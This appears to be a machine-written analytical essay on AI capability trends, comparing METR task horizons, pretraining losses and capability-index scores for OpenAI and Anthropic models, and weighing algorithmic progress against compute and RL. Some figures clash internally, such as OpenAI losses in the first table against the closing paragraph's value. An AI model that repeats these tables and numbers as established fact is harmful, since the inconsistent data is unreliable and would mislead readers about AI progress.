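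METR measures task lengths mostly on software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now complete 27-hour tasks half of the time, up from about one-hour tasks in March 2025. This length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons* had earlier found the same pace, up from about threefold per year before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

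The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

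METR's headline tasks also have answers that a program can check, and RL works best on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The trend on checkable tasks may therefore overstate progress in work that requires judgment, and it gives extra weight to skills that RL improves.

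Neither scale has units of equal value. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has such units, so we can't say whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as one from 170 to 180.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in December 2026 alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers from the charts. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within one company's series.

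| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o1 and o3 both scored higher on the index. If the 0.028 fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 accounted for the whole 10-point rise in the index between them, then o3's smaller fall would account for less than 1 of its 22 points. By this rough estimate, the rest must have come from RL, longer reasoning and other changes that pretraining loss does not measure.

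Greenblatt estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. This growth sped up while OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling slowly.

### Better algorithms at fixed compute

Compute is an even less reliable guide to ability than loss, because a better algorithm can lower the loss without any more of it. If an improvement makes training *e* times more efficient, a run with compute *C* does as well as an older run with *eC*, and the reducible loss becomes

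$$R\propto (eC)^{-\gamma}$$

With the corrected exponent of 0.178, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year would lower the reducible loss by 18% a year with no increase in compute. A sixfold yearly gain would lower it by 27% a year. At the sixfold rate, two years and five months of better algorithms would lower the loss as much as the seventyfold increase in compute between GPT generations.

The threefold rate that Ord cites is based on perplexity, while Ho and colleagues' estimate of about sixfold is based on benchmark performance. The sixfold rate may include improvements in data and post-training that make a model more useful without lowering its loss, so it would be a mistake to use the full rate in the formula.

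How much an algorithm reduces the compute needed also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces compute by a factor of 1.1 for a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 for a run of 10²⁵. If a developer adopts the design while moving to larger runs, there is no single correct way to divide the combined gain between algorithms and compute.

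Anthropic's recent models show that ability can rise without enormous training runs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4, and at most half of GPT-4.5's total if that model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The Claude figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there notes that because McCandlish said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

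Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and pretraining loss now reflects a model's ability much better than its training compute does. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. Slow growth in the size of individual training runs therefore doesn't imply slow growth in capability, or even in a company's total use of compute.

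### The faster fall of 2026

Developers have called recent pretraining runs successful, usually without giving numbers. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said in November 2025 that the improvement in pretraining from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any his team had seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not separate their effects.

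Using published losses, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as four to ten times. Capabilities have also improved faster, but the speedup is much smaller. On the Epoch index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain compares with an earlier trend of 14 points a year.

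Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though he notes that OpenAI describes the held-out sample as small. Newer training data may also resemble OpenAI's code more closely, which would lower the loss on that code by more than it improved the model elsewhere. Anthropic's series gives only partial support for a sudden change. If unreleased models are included, the company's lowest loss fell about 2.4 times as fast from April to November 2026 as from March 2023 to February 2025.

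Anthropic's 2026 models allow a closer look at loss and ability together:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and the index correlate at −0.95 across these seven models. But later models also tended to score higher, and the company was improving other things over the same months, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss, and the internal model from August scored lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss.

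### Dividing the credit

Pachocki writes that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan, by contrast, stresses the large gains from RL that pretraining loss doesn't measure. He adds that a developer could raise the loss, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without harming the model's performance after RL.

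Part of their disagreement has no single numerical answer, because pretraining and RL reinforce each other. Suppose a model scores 100 with an old base and no RL, 105 with a better base and no RL, 110 with the old base and RL, and 125 with the better base and RL. The better base adds 5 points without RL and 15 points with it, and both figures are valid measures of its contribution.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison at the frontier is between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which were post-trained in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower and its score was 2.0 points higher. At that rate, the full drop in loss from Fable 5 to the November internal model would account for about 8 of the 16 points gained. This estimate is very weak because a 2-point gap between two models could be noise. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score on the public index, for example, runs from 151.5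 to 158.4.

How much of the improvement lower loss explains therefore depends on the period. Up to GPT-4, it can explain most of the gain on exams. It explains very little of OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o3. In 2026, loss and ability improved together at both companies, but the gain in ability for a given drop in loss varied. At the GPT-4.5 rate, the drop from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have added about 50 points to the index. The index rose by 27, even with another year and a half of work on RL. Lower loss probably contributed a substantial part of that rise, but the published figures are not enough to determine the share. Either company could narrow the range by putting an old and a new base model through the same RL and publishing both scores.
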